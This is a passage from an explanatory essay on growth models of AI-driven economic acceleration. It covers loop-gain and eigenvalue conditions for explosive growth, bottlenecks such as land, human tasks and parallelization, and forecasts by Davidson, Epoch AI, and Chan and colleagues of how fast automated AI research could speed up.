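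One can check the proof by assuming that, near the explosion, capital and ideas each grow like a power of 1/(T − t), where T − t is the time left, and choosing the powers so that both equations hold. With α = 0.6, the powers are 20 for capital and 9 for ideas. Output grows like the 21st power, so it does grow faster than capital.

### An error, a correction and a shorter proof

The condition was in print for years with a faulty proof. Aghion and his co-authors also ignored depreciation and looked for a single inequality in A. They multiplied the growth rate of capital by the growth rate of ideas, then used a chain of inequalities to conclude that the growth rate of ideas rises at least as fast as a positive power of A, which would have been enough for an explosion. The last step was wrong. Chad Jones, one of the co-authors, has since noted the error in the margin of the copy on his website,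 and he credits Trammell with finding it and supplying a correct proof.

Trammell also reviewed the chapter for The Unjournal, which commissions public evaluations of research. His *Evaluation 2 of 'Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth'* (2023) gave it 92 out of 100. In The Unjournal's *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, which collects the reviews and the authors' reply, he notes that the online copy already corrected five mistakes and that he had found five more. None of them overturned the chapter's central conclusions, but he wrote that they make it harder to trust any result one hasn't checked. The authors replied that they agreed with all of the reviewers' points.

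Jones was happy to see that Trammell's proof was not trivial, but suspected that there was a cleaner one. He added the problem of finding it to the questions he used to test AI models. On 13 December 2025 he gave the problem to OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.2 Pro, which produced the proof by power substitution. Jones published the proof on 2 January 2026, called it elegant and wrote that he wished he had thought of it in 2017.

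The prompt reprinted in the note already included the definition of γ and the condition that a singularity occurs if γ is above 1. The AI model therefore had to prove a condition it had been given, which is easier than discovering one. Its main tool, a substitution for Bernoulli equations, was also standard, and economists had long used it on the Solow model. The original authors had missed that it works on both stocks at once.

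### Why depreciation creates no threshold for collapse

With capital alone and α above 1, an economy that starts with too little capital shrinks towards nothing. In the two-stock model with α below 1, a loop gain above 1 leads to an explosion from any starting point with some capital and some ideas.

The difference comes from output per unit of capital. When capital is scarce, this ratio is low if α is above 1 but high if α is below 1. Suppose a disaster leaves an economy with the saving and depreciation rates of the running example with only 0.01 units of capital:

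| | Output | Investment | Depreciation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital alone, α = 1.5 | 0.001 | 0.00024 | 0.0006 |
| Capital and ideas, α = 0.6, A = 1 | 0.063 | 0.015 | 0.0006 |

The first economy invests less than half of what it needs to maintain its capital, and it dies out. The second invests 25 times what it needs and recovers quickly. If it had too much capital instead, the stock would shrink, but only towards its steady state for the current level of ideas:

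K* = (sA^σ/δ)^(1/(1−α))

Ideas don't wear out in this model, so A keeps rising as long as there is any capital to do research with. Every new idea raises K*, and capital rises toward it.

Jones's note omits the formal argument that this slow climb turns into an explosion, but the two derivations explain why depreciation doesn't change the condition. While growth is slow compared with the depreciation rate, capital stays close to s/δ times output, so the short argument's assumption is nearly true, and the growth of ideas speeds up if γ is above 1. Once growth is fast, depreciation is small compared with investment, and the proof by power substitution applies with the same condition.

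A threshold for collapse returns if ideas can also be lost. Suppose a constant share of the idea stock disappears each year because people forget techniques or stop passing them on. With γ above 1, there is a combination of capital and ideas at which new capital and new ideas just replace what is lost, and an economy that starts with less of both shrinks towards nothing. Technology decays in Roodman's larger model, which is why the economy in that model could sink into a poverty trap. A threshold also returns if machines do all of the production, because output per unit of capital then no longer rises as capital shrinks. If the machines initially produce too little to replace themselves, they may wear out before research has improved them enough.

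## What weakens or breaks the loop

If machines do all of the production, the loop gain is infinite, and growth explodes no matter how hard new ideas are to find. The equations behind that result leave out anything that output can't buy more of. They also assume that no task needs a person, that more research effort always speeds up research, and that people keep saving.

### Land and other fixed inputs

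Saving can't produce more land. Suppose machines do all the work, land earns 5 percent of income and the production function is Cobb–Douglas. Trammell and Korinek point out that this is Solow's model with machines as capital and land in place of workers, so capital's share, α, is 0.95.

Without technological progress, growth in this economy has to stop. In the running example, it stops only as capital approaches about a trillion times its starting level. The gap between the capital-output ratio and its steady state closes by 0.3 percent a year. After 50 years, capital has risen about a thousandfold and is still growing 11 percent a year. Its growth rate takes 270 years to fall to 3 percent and about 550 years to fall to 1 percent.

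If technology improves at the rate g, long-run growth is g/(1−α), as in Solow's model. Full automation raises α from one third to 0.95, which raises growth from 1.5 times g to 20 times g. Technological progress of 1.5 percent a year would then support growth of 30 percent. Land stops the growth rate from rising forever, but Trammell and Korinek call this a technicality when α is close to 1. If machines also do research, the growth rate may keep rising despite land, because with α at 0.95 the loop gain is above 1 whenever σβ/(1−φ) is above 0.05.

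The Cobb–Douglas form makes the loop easier to sustain because it lets machines make up for scarce land without limit. If land, energy or minerals are gross complements to machines, the share of income going to these resources rises towards 100 percent as machines multiply. Output then grows only as fast as technology makes the resources more productive.

How soon land and energy limit growth depends on how much of them is still unused. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that people use about a thousandth as much energy as the Earth receives from the sun, and have built on 1.5 million of the 100 million square kilometres of habitable land. They conclude that output could rise about a hundredfold even if each unit of it kept needing as much land and energy as today. They think this would allow growth above 30 percent a year if the transition to full automation takes 20 years or less. This is slightly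 too generous, since a hundredfold rise spread evenly over 20 years is 26 percent a year, and at 30 percent output would reach that limit in under 18 years. Limits of this kind would therefore allow only a short period of very fast growth.

Trammell and Korinek expect growth to keep accelerating until the resource share rises enough to push the loop gain below 1. So far the share is not noticeably rising. They also cite estimates that firms can hardly replace energy with other inputs in the short run but can do so much more easily over longer periods. The long-run estimates are reassuring about growth at today's pace. But if the economy doubled every two or three years, firms would have little time to find substitutes, so the short-run estimates might apply instead.

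### Tasks that stay human

A shortage of people can hold back output in the same way as a shortage of land. Suppose output requires two equally important kinds of task, with an elasticity of substitution of 1/2 between them:

Y = 2/(1/M + 1/H)

M and H are the amounts of each kind of work done. Both start at 1, with half the workforce on each kind, and then machines take over the first kind.

| Machine tasks (M) | Output if displaced workers stop working | Output if they move to the human tasks | Output if they stop working and the elasticity is 1 |
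|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.33 | 2.00 | 1.41 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 3.33 | 3.16 |
| 1,000 | 2.00 | 3.99 | 31.6 |
| infinite | 2 | 4 | infinite |

With an elasticity of 1/2, even infinitely productive machines can only double output, or quadruple it if the displaced workers help with the remaining tasks. Accumulating capital also lowers the capital exponent α. When machine work M is 10 and human work H is still 1, another 1 percent of machine work raises output by only 0.09 percent. Only automating more tasks can raise α again.

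Farming illustrates this mechanism. In his review of Davidson's study, *Comments on “Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?”*, Benjamin Jones mentions an Illinois farmer who in 2018 harvested 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours with one combine harvester. Agriculture has fallen from about half of GDP to a couple of percent, so even feats like this hardly affect total output.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, call the tasks that hold output back "weak links". Suppose tasks that account for a share x of GDP become infinitely productive and nothing else changes. With ε for the elasticity between tasks, output rises by a factor of

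(1/(1−x))^(ε/(1−ε))

Their preferred elasticity is 0.3. At that value, infinitely productive software would add less than 1 percent to output, because software accounts for about 2 percent of GDP. Making all cognitive work infinitely productive would add 18 percent, based on their estimate that it accounts for a third of GDP. The result is very sensitive to the elasticity. At 0.75, the same change to cognitive work would more than triple output.

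Benjamin Jones and Davidson had already disagreed over a calculation like this. Jones wrote that if AI became infinitely productive at half of all tasks, income per person would rise by only 50 percent. Davidson replied that a standard elasticity of 2/3 gives a fourfold increase. The formula confirms Davidson's figure and gives Jones's at an elasticity of about 0.37, so the choice of elasticity could explain most of the gap. Erdil and Besiroglu cite a range of 0.45 to 0.87 for the elasticity between capital and labour. This differs slightly from the elasticity between tasks, because firms can also replace workers by automating more tasks, which makes capital and labour look more substitutable than the tasks are.

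The formula also ignores the possibility that displaced workers move to other tasks. Erdil and Besiroglu let all inputs move to the tasks that machines can't do. If those are 10 percent of tasks and the elasticity is 1/2, output rises a hundredfold, compared with tenfold under the formula. Even at Jones and Tonetti's elasticity of 0.3, output rises 27-fold with reallocation and 2.7-fold without it. Retraining most of the workforce as nurses and electricians would take time, but a 27-fold gain spread over a decade would still mean growth of 39 percent a year.

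These effects, however large, raise the level of output but not its long-run growth rate. If 5 percent of tasks always need a person, output eventually grows only as fast as people get better at those tasks or more people do them. Jones and Tonetti suggest that such tasks, at least for several decades, may include running a kindergarten classroom and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. A permanent share of human tasks therefore rules out infinite output, but it doesn't rule out a period of growth above 30 percent a year.

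Growth can continue if the human share of tasks keeps shrinking, because the same workers concentrate on fewer tasks. Trammell and Korinek show that if machines are plentiful and take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, output grows exponentially, at a rate equal to that fraction divided by 1 − ε. Jones and Tonetti estimate that American private business has automated about 1.7 percent of its remaining human tasks a year since 1950. With an elasticity ε of 0.3, this implies growth of 2.4 percent a year, close to the 2.3 percent they find for the effectiveness of labour. They conclude that if automation had stopped in 1950, at least 87 percent of later productivity growth would have been lost.

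The weak point is the automation rate, which comes from asking ChatGPT's Deep Research tool which tasks machines performed in each decade. Jones and Tonetti call this a "heroic measurement". In their main estimate, machines improve at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people do. If the true automation rate was half their estimate, that minimum falls to 0.1 points.

In the forecasts, new ideas and automation speed each other up. If AI continues the pattern of private business as a whole, growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. If the whole economy behaves like the computer industry, income becomes infinite around 2060. Both figures come from a draft marked preliminary. In this model, weak links delay the explosion, but whether it happens depends on how quickly machines improve and take over the remaining tasks.

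Chad Jones notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still decide which matrix to invert. He stresses that growth accelerates only after machines have taken over the vast majority of such tasks. Coey, in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), attributes much of the gap between economists' forecasts and those of AI companies to this view of bottlenecks. Bayesian Investor's critique, *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), predicts growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040, compared with 13 percent in the fastest of Jones and Tonetti's scenarios, because it expects earlier automation.

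An explosion may not require machines to take over the last task. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), the human-only share of AI research tasks shrinks by a fixed percentage for every 1 percent improvement in AI technology, so it never reaches zero. But with plentiful machines and an elasticity of 1/2, each halving of the human share quadruples the research that the same people can support. The bottleneck therefore eases more quickly as progress speeds up. Davidson and colleagues likewise find that bottlenecks don't prevent an explosion in their model if automation advances fast enough.

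Benjamin Jones raises another objection, which applies even to full automation. Self-driving cars replace drivers, but more of them won't get anyone across town faster, and may cause more congestion. To raise living standards thirty percent a year, someone would have to invent much faster vehicles. Davidson answered that giving everyone the consumption of people who now spend $1 million a year would raise average income about a hundredfold with few new inventions. Jones replied that this describes poor people catching up, which bad government and corruption often prevent, and that growth models describe the richest economies. He seems right about what the models cover. His reply also makes the research half of the loop more important, since growth at the frontier would depend on new kinds of goods.

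### Research that cannot be split up

The replication argument doesn't apply to research, because a second laboratory that makes the same discoveries as the first adds almost nothing, while a second workshop doubles output. The standard research equation allows for some duplication, since doubling research effort can less than double the flow of ideas. But it still implies that enough researchers could produce any number of ideas in a single day.

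Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that it is implausible that adding researchers could speed up growth without limit. A robot factory can't double its productivity in ten minutes, no matter how many of today's engineers join its staff. They have to find, install and test improvements, usually several times over. Romer capped the growth of knowledge in his 1986 model for much the same reason.

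Trammell's report, written for the research organisation Epoch AI, adds what he calls parallelization technology to the usual model. It includes anything that helps researchers divide up work and combine the results, such as software for coordinating teams of AI agents. Either researchers or this technology can be the scarcer input, and the scarcer one sets the pace:

- If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as research inputs grow, the usual condition for an explosion still holds.
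- If it improves more slowly than that, but faster than the technological frontier, growth still explodes, only later.
- If it improves just fast enough to sustain exponential growth, automating research may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely.

Whether growth explodes can depend on a small difference in how the ceiling on technology's growth rate responds to better technology. If technology can at first grow by no more than 20 percent a year, however many machines do research, and this ceiling never moves, then technology growing at the ceiling doubles every three and a half years indefinitely. If each doubling of technology instead raises the ceiling by a tenth, growth can reach 30 percent a year after 12 years and become infinite after 36.

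Developers can't run every step of AI research in parallel. Each stage of a training run has to wait for the one before, and more chips allow more runs without making any single run shorter. There also has to be enough useful work for a million AI researchers to do. Benjamin Jones adds that theories need new facts, and if an AI system concluded that it needed a larger particle collider, it would have to wait years for one.

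However, AI systems can share code and experimental records without years of training, so Trammell expects a large one-time improvement in coordination when they take over from people. Trammell and Korinek suggest that large, well-integrated systems might keep reducing the penalty for working in parallel. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) credits Trammell with an earlier version of the argument, in which the penalty rises because a growing population of AI researchers would do the most easily divided tasks first, leaving the harder-to-divide ones.

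Trammell thinks a lack of researchers has usually been the tighter limit, so past data can't settle this. He proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed time and measuring where extra agents stop helping. Until someone does this, a loop gain estimated from historical growth shows that an explosion is possible, but not that it would happen.

Each trip around the loop also takes time, which Ord calls the generation time. Capability can become infinite in finite time only if these times shrink towards zero fast enough, as doubling times do in an explosion. If every trip takes at least a week, at most 52 fit into a year, so the AI system's capability stays finite at every date, however much each trip adds. A minimum generation time, like a fixed delay in installing capital, therefore prevents growth to infinity but still allows growth to accelerate.

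Research may also become unprofitable. An inventor profits from a better process only until someone else invents an even better one. As inventions arrive faster, that period shrinks towards zero, and so does the incentive to fund research. Trammell and Korinek note that this prevents explosive growth in some models even though capital does all the research. The effect is weaker if governments pay for the research, or if one firm makes most of the inventions and so mainly replaces its own.

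### Saving

A lower saving rate, s, only delays an explosion, because s does not appear in the loop gain. Preventing an explosion would require the saving rate to keep falling as people grow richer.

Rising interest rates usually keep it from falling fast enough. Trammell and Korinek base this result on a standard model of saving, in which

growth of consumption = (r − d)/η

where r is the interest rate, d measures impatience and η measures how strongly people resist putting off consumption. With d at 2 percent and η at 2, people choose consumption growth of 4 percent a year when the interest rate is 10 percent, and 19 percent when it is 40 percent. Higher returns make them want faster growth, and they have to save to get it. In the economy with Y = BK, the saving rate settles towards 1/η as machines become more productive. That is a half if η is 2 and a tenth if η is 10. Once s has stopped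 falling, growth accelerates as it did with a constant saving rate.

The exception is an η that rises quickly enough with consumption, but saving then has to fall steeply. If capital alone drives growth, with α = 1.5 and no depreciation, the saving rate must fall by at least a third of a percent for every 1 percent rise in output. A society that starts out saving 24 percent of its output could save at most about 11 percent after output rises tenfold, and about 5 percent after it rises tenfold again.

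Automation could also change the saving rate by shifting income towards owners of capital. Trammell and Korinek cite evidence that people who live mainly on wages save less than those who live mainly on capital income, so this shift would raise the rate. But in some models they cite, retirees own most of the capital and spend much of what they earn from it, so the shift would lower the rate.

### The charge that the explosion is trivial

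The Foundation for American Innovation objects to this whole approach, calling the growth forecast by Davidson and by Erdil and Besiroglu "a trivial consequence" of the knife-edge in the AK model. It argues that once they let AI replace all labour, output depends on capital alone with an exponent of 1 or more, and explosive growth follows automatically.

The charge is fair for capital alone, since growth explodes after a few lines of algebra if α is above 1, and the model provides no evidence that it is. But the charge fails once ideas accumulate too. With σ = 1, φ = 0 and α = 0.6, growth explodes even though people still do half of the research. Erdil and Besiroglu likewise found that growth can explode with α as low as 0.68 if machines do the research. They took a figure of 0.32 for σβ/(1−φ) from a study by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, and growth explodes if that figure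 and α add up to more than 1. The essay itself reports the 0.68 figure. Growth above 30 percent a year also doesn't require an exponent of 1, because an automated economy with scarce land can reach that rate through steady technological progress.

The essay responds that the 0.32 won't last and should drift towards zero without a major breakthrough. It compares AI workers to migrant workers in Qatar, who are so plentiful that an extra one adds little to output. That comparison confuses returns to one input with returns to scale. Adding workers alone does run into diminishing returns, but in Erdil and Besiroglu's model the buildings and equipment multiply too. Doubt about the estimate itself is a more serious objection, but growth could still accelerate even if the estimate were much too high. With α at 0.95, growth accelerates as long as the true figure stays above 0.05, less than a sixth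 of the estimate.

A better argument in the essay is that research may have to be spread over more and more products. A pizzeria can use its profits to find better ways of making pizza, but people eventually want hamburgers, and much of what it learned about pizza won't help. If the number of products grows as fast as the amount of research, each product gets no more research than before, and growth need not accelerate. Newer growth models include this effect. Erdil and Besiroglu cite studies in which the kind of research equation used here fits recent data better than the alternatives, but the evidence comes from economies where people did the research.

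The essay also argues that demand will run out, because people are the final customers and have only 24 hours in a day. If the owners of capital spent all their income on more capital, they would end up with the equivalent of China's ghost cities. In the model, this is an argument about saving. People who already have nearly everything they want gain little from waiting for more, so η rises with consumption. Trammell and Korinek allow an exception for the case where it rises fast enough. The objection is therefore consistent with the theory, but it holds only if people's wants run out quickly, and the essay doesn't estimate how quickly they do.

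### Regulation and slow adoption

Even if the loop could produce explosive growth, it may run slowly if governments restrict AI or firms take decades to adopt it. Erdil and Besiroglu consider a ten-thousandfold rise in output, which would mean growth of only 12 percent a year if spread evenly over 80 years. They think full automation would take 30 to 40 years at the slowest, which implies growth of 26 to 36 percent a year. Growth probably wouldn't be even, though. If tasks are gross complements, most of the gain comes at the end, when automating the last few tasks removes the remaining bottlenecks.

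Benjamin Jones doubts that societies could adjust so fast. Doubling productivity every two and a half years would mean replacing most equipment repeatedly, and airlines and pilots would fight any invention that made them obsolete. He also points out that most people live in countries that don't make full use of existing technology. Davidson agrees that resistance could cause a significant delay but thinks it wouldn't be permanent. If one region let AI and robots automate its economy, it would outgrow the others until they copied it or became a small part of the world economy.

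Erdil and Besiroglu also think regulation is unlikely to block growth above 30 percent a year. England banned skilled workers from emigrating and restricted exports of machinery during the Industrial Revolution, but people smuggled out machines and blueprints until Parliament gave up in the 1840s. Because England was trying to keep its technology from foreigners, this is weaker evidence about whether governments can restrict a technology at home, where voters may fear for their jobs. Davidson's single region would also need chips, energy and minerals, and if it imported them, other countries could slow its growth without automating their own economies.

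## How models of AI progress use feedback loops

If people can build AI systems that do human work, labour can once again accumulate as output grows. This last happened in developed countries before about 1880, when more output still led to more people and growth was speeding up. Davidson built his 2021 study around this parallel.

### AI systems as extra workers

His example is deliberately extreme. Google announces tomorrow that it has AI robots that can do any task a human worker can, for less money. The economy's labour is then the human workforce plus a stock of robots, R, and people add to that stock as they add to any other capital:

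dR/dt = sY − δR

More ideas raise output, more output can be invested in more robots, and robots doing research find more ideas. With the round exponents used earlier, this feedback loop raises the sum of the exponents on accumulable inputs from 0.8 back to 1.3, so growth becomes explosive instead of fading.

AI could matter even if it falls well short of this. Davidson thinks growth above 30 percent a year would require AI that greatly speeds up automation across a very wide range of tasks, including production, research and the rollout of new technology.

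He also has an argument for people who trust none of the growth models. Growth has sped up greatly before, for reasons nobody fully understands, so about 120 years of steady growth can't rule out another acceleration. This justifies a probability above zero, but gives little idea of what that probability should be.

Davidson concluded that growth above 30 percent a year by 2100 is "plausible but far from certain". He put the chance that sufficiently advanced AI arrives in time at more than 30 percent, and the chance that it then produces such growth at more than a third. Multiplying the two gives his overall figure of more than 10 percent. He also found stagnation highly plausible, because slower population growth means fewer new researchers.

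Only the second of those probabilities comes from growth theory. He took the timing of advanced AI, which he says was "not a focus", from other work. The estimates he cites for human-level AI or full automation by 2080 range from about 15 percent in his own earlier report to about 70 percent in Cotra's. The study therefore removes an objection to forecasts of advanced AI this century without adding evidence for them. Citing its 10 percent as economic support for such a forecast is circular, because that figure already depends on one.

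Economists who forecast growth were far more sceptical. In the most recent survey Davidson could find, every expert thought it at least 90 percent likely that growth in output per person would average below 5 percent a year until 2100. But the survey included growth rates only for the twentieth century, and had no mention of AI and no question about explosive growth. The respondents rated their expertise at 6 out of 10 on average. Their answers are therefore weak evidence about what AI robots would do, though they are a good guide to what economists expect if nothing unusual happens.

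### Splitting the loop into stocks

The robots in Davidson's example are a single stock, but the amount of work AI can do depends on several things that improve at different speeds. Later models usually keep track of four:

- Software is the quality of the algorithms and training methods. Better software gets more work out of the same chips.
- Chip technology is the amount of computing that a given sum of money buys.
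- General technology is everything else that makes the economy more productive.
- Capital includes the chips themselves, the data centres and the factories.

Research adds to the first three and saving adds to the fourth. Software and chips have recently improved so fast that a model with a single average stock of ideas would leave out most of what is happening. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues on their 2026 paper, cites estimates that the world's stock of AI computing has doubled every seven months since 2022. The computing needed to train an AI model to a given standard has fallen by about two thirds a year since 2012.

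Davidson published his first model of this kind in a 2023 report, which he introduced in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*. He assumes that AI capabilities rise continuously with the computing used in training and with work on algorithms. He combines these into "effective compute", the amount of computing adjusted for the quality of the algorithms. According to *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, the model combines Cotra's method for forecasting AI, which estimates how much computing human-level AI would need, with economic models of automation such as that of Aghion, Jones and Jones.

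Users of Davidson's model enter the effective compute needed for AI that could readily do all cognitive tasks, and how many times larger this is than the amount needed for AI that could do 20 percent of them, weighted by economic value. Davidson's best guess for this gap, in the abstract published by Open Philanthropy, is a factor of 10,000. The model then simulates AI systems helping with research and production as they improve, and calculates how long it takes to cross the gap. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* reports that this takes about three years, with significantly superhuman AI within another year. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* is a version with inputs anyone can change.

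The size of the gap matters at least as much as the feedback. At the rates in the 2026 column, computing grows a little more than threefold a year and algorithms improve threefold, so effective compute rises about tenfold a year. Without any acceleration, it would cross a ten-thousandfold gap in four years and a hundred-millionfold gap in eight. The comparison is rough, because the stock of all AI chips isn't the computing that goes into one training run. Still, it suggests that the guess of 10,000 is the first thing to question about the three-year figure. That figure also measures only the time between two levels of capability, and firms might take much longer to put such systems to work.

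Epoch AI, which wrote the code for Davidson's model, released its own model, GATE (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous), in 2025. GATE also links effective compute to the share of tasks that AI can do, and that share to output. The main difference is that Davidson's model largely assumes how fast spending on AI grows, while GATE calculates how much people would choose to invest given what AI will earn them. GATE also makes very rapid expansion expensive, which slows the loop. Users set the amount of computing needed for full automation, the returns to research and how easily one task can replace another. The model then projects investment, computing, automation and world output over time.

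Simulations like these give dates, but it is hard to see which assumption produces them.

### A network of research sectors

Davidson then worked with the economists Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek to find an explicit condition for explosive growth. In their 2026 model, research takes place in several sectors whose discoveries help each other, which they call an innovation network. For example, better software speeds up chip design, and better chips speed up work on software. This technological feedback loop operates alongside an economic one, in which higher output funds more research. Growth explodes if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns to ideas.

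To apply this to more than one stock, list how strongly each stock affects every other. The resulting table is a feedback matrix. Here is an invented one for software and chip technology:

| | If software is 1% better | If chips are 1% better |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly additions to software rise by | 0.7% | 0.4% |
| Yearly additions to chip technology rise by | 0.4% | 0.7% |

If only software or only chips improved, progress would fade, because the exponent of 0.7 is below 1. But if both stocks rise by 1 percent, the yearly additions to both rise by 1.1 percent, so together they behave like capital with an exponent of 1.1, and growth explodes.

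The number 1.1 is the matrix's largest eigenvalue. In general, one looks for a proportion between the stocks such that, when they rise in that proportion, their yearly additions rise in the same proportion. The factor between the two rises is the eigenvalue. Growth explodes if the largest one is above 1, provided every stock affects every other at least indirectly. For a matrix with a and d on the diagonal and b and c off it, the largest eigenvalue is

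(a + d)/2 + √[((a − d)/2)² + bc]

The eigenvalue depends on the stocks' effects on each other only through the product of those effects, bc. If better chips helped software twice as much as before (0.8) and better software helped chips half as much (0.2), the eigenvalue would still be 1.1, but software would improve by 2 percent for every 1 percent improvement in chips. If better software stopped helping chip design altogether, the product would be zero, the eigenvalue would be 0.7, and growth would fade even though better chips still helped software.

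The two-stock condition for capital and ideas is a special case. Its matrix has α and φ on the diagonal and σ and β off the diagonal, and the largest eigenvalue is above 1 exactly when the loop gain γ is above 1. For example, when α = 0.6, β = 0.5, σ = 1 and φ = 0, γ is 1.25 and the largest eigenvalue is 1.07.

For any number of stocks, leaving out depreciation, the proof is short. Each stock's growth rate changes at a percentage rate equal to the growth of its yearly additions minus its own growth. With suitable weights, which the matrix supplies, the average of these changes equals (e − 1) times the average growth rate, where e is the largest eigenvalue. Let G be the geometric mean of the growth rates with the same weights. A geometric mean never exceeds the ordinary one, so if e is above 1,

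dG/dt ≥ (e − 1)G²

and G reaches infinity within 1/((e − 1)G₀) years, where G₀ is its starting value. If e is below 1, G falls.

### Why 13 percent could be enough

Davidson and colleagues estimate that growth would become explosive if AI took over 13 percent of the tasks that people now do in each sector. Their estimate uses only labour's share of income, how quickly returns to research diminish in each sector, and the share of tasks that AI does.

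A stripped-down version with round numbers shows how the threshold can be so low. Let the amount of AI labour be software quality times chip quality times capital. Suppose 1 percent more research effort eventually improves software by 1 percent, chips by 5 percent and general technology by 0.3 percent, and labour's share of income is 0.6. Then ask how much AI labour comes back, through each sector, from 1 percent more of it:

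| Sector | AI labour gained if AI does all the human tasks there |
|---|---|
| Software research | 1% |
| Chip research | 5% |
| General research | 0.5% |
| Production | 1% |

In the last two rows, the gain comes through capital. General technology improves by 0.3 percent, and once people have reinvested the extra output, capital is 0.5 percent higher (0.3/0.6). The four gains add up to 7.5 percent. If AI does only a share f of the human tasks in each sector, the total is 7.5f percent, which passes 1 percent when f is 13.3 percent.

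The close match with the published figure is partly luck. In the full model, automating a task in chip research counts about ten times as much as automating one in production, while in this version it counts five times as much. Chip research matters more in both because the difficulty of finding new ideas has grown much more slowly for chips than elsewhere, so a little automation there has a large effect.

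Similar increases in automation can also have very different effects on growth. Davidson and colleagues calculate that 8 percent automation would double the economy's steady growth rate, and another 5 percentage points would make growth explosive. Below that threshold, the feedback loop multiplies growth that comes from outside it. If each round of feedback adds half as much growth as the previous round, the total is twice the initial amount, and if each adds nine tenths as much, the total is ten times the initial amount.

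Past automation gives good reason to distrust the 13 percent figure. At the rate Jones and Tonetti estimated, American private business has automated 13 percent of its remaining human tasks roughly every eight years since 1950, yet growth has not exploded. The comparison is inexact because better software increases the amount of AI labour but not the number of combine harvesters. Still, it suggests that something in the economy limits how much automation raises growth. The most likely candidate, which Davidson and colleagues name themselves, is bottlenecks from human tasks, but their calculation rules these out by using the Cobb–Douglas form.

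### The six-year figure

In the paper's simple simulation, calibrated to trends in AI progress, the model reaches a singularity within six years if AI does all software research and 5 percent of the human tasks in other sectors. A singularity here means that values in the model become infinite at a finite date.

With the round numbers above, software research alone would return 1 percent for every 1 percent of extra AI labour, which is the borderline case. Also automating 5 percent of the tasks in the other three sectors raises the total to 1.325 percent, mostly through chip research, so modest automation outside software research can decide the outcome.

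Several assumptions lie behind the six years:

- The automation has already happened when the clock starts. The simulation does not predict when AI will do all software research.
- Tasks that people still do never hold back the rest, because of the Cobb–Douglas form.
- Returns to research stay at the levels that economists estimated from past data, even when research effort is many times larger than it has ever been.
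- Software and chips start out improving at their recent, very fast rates.
- Nothing physical limits how quickly people can build computing capacity.

Davidson and colleagues call the calculation illustrative and "back-of-the-envelope". In their column they say that tasks that remain hard to automate, limits on building computing capacity and the pace of automation will affect whether the loops take hold and how fast. The six-year figure is therefore best read as the speed of the loop if nothing slowed it, and it would be a mistake to add it to the date when some company announces an automated AI researcher.

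### From a condition to a date

The eigenvalue condition can be used to tell whether growth accelerates, but it gives almost no information about when. For the invented matrix, as for capital alone without depreciation, an economy that starts out growing ten times as fast explodes in a tenth of the time. Davidson and colleagues warn that an economy just past the threshold may take many decades to explode.

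Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, go from a condition to a date step by step. Their 22 authors include people at OpenAI and Anthropic, as well as Davidson and Korinek, so the paper isn't an independent check on the one above. They consider software alone, with the stock of chips held roughly constant and AI doing all the research. Software quality A then follows the usual research equation without capital:

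dA/dt = A^φ S^λ

Better software lets the same chips run proportionally more AI researchers, so research effort S is proportional to A. That makes dA/dt proportional to A^(φ+λ), and progress accelerates if φ + λ is above 1. Chan and colleagues write this condition as r > 1, where r = λ/(1 − φ) is the return to research effort.

They average estimates from three fields of AI research to get 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for 1 − φ, which makes r about 1.39. The growth rate of software is then proportional to A to the power 0.39. Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 1.31, so the next doubling takes 76 percent as long. They set the first doubling at 4.5 months, the recent pace for training efficiency. Nine doublings then take about 17 months. By the end, progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start, so a year's worth of progress at the original pace takes about five weeks. If the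 equation still held, A would become infinite about two months later.

The condition depends on the ratio of λ to 1 − φ, but the date depends on the difference between them and on the starting speed:

| λ | 1 − φ | r | First doubling | Progress is ten times as fast after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 1.01 | 1.39 | 4.5 months | 17 months |
| 0.70 | 0.505 | 1.39 | 4.5 months | 32 months |
| 1.40 | 1.01 | 1.39 | 12 months | 46 months |
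| 1.11 | 1.01 | 1.10 | 4.5 months | 60 months |

Every row satisfies the condition. The second row has the same r as the first but takes nearly twice as long. It may also be more realistic, because a λ above 1, as in the first row, means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the number of ideas they find. Ord explains that growth models usually assume a λ of at most 1 because researchers duplicate each other's work.

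Delays slow the acceleration further. In the first row, the ninth doubling takes only 16 days, but Chan and colleagues note that a large training run can take three months or more. If AI researchers get an upgrade only every three months and work with the old software in between, with everything else as in the first row, progress becomes ten times as fast after 27 months instead of 17. After a year and a half, software is about 18 times better than at the start, compared with almost 2,000 times better without delays.

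Developers might avoid part of this delay by repeatedly improving one model after its main training, or by training more efficiently so that reaching a given capability takes less computation. Chan and colleagues mention both methods but say it is unclear how much either can achieve.

The 17 months also start only once AI does all the research. Chan and colleagues report that, by Anthropic's own measure, in August 2026 AI completed 26 percent of the company's research and development work with only high-level human supervision, up from 1 percent in March. A forecast from today has to add the time needed to automate the rest, and the last tasks may be the hardest. It should also include the acceleration from partial automation, which the software-only calculation leaves out.

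### Software alone, or chips and factories too

The software feedback loop is the fastest because developers can put an improved AI system to work on research almost immediately, whereas better chips require years of manufacturing and construction. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a summary of work by Daniel Eth and Davidson, argues that the first AI systems able to fully automate AI development could produce far more advanced ones within months, without additional chips.

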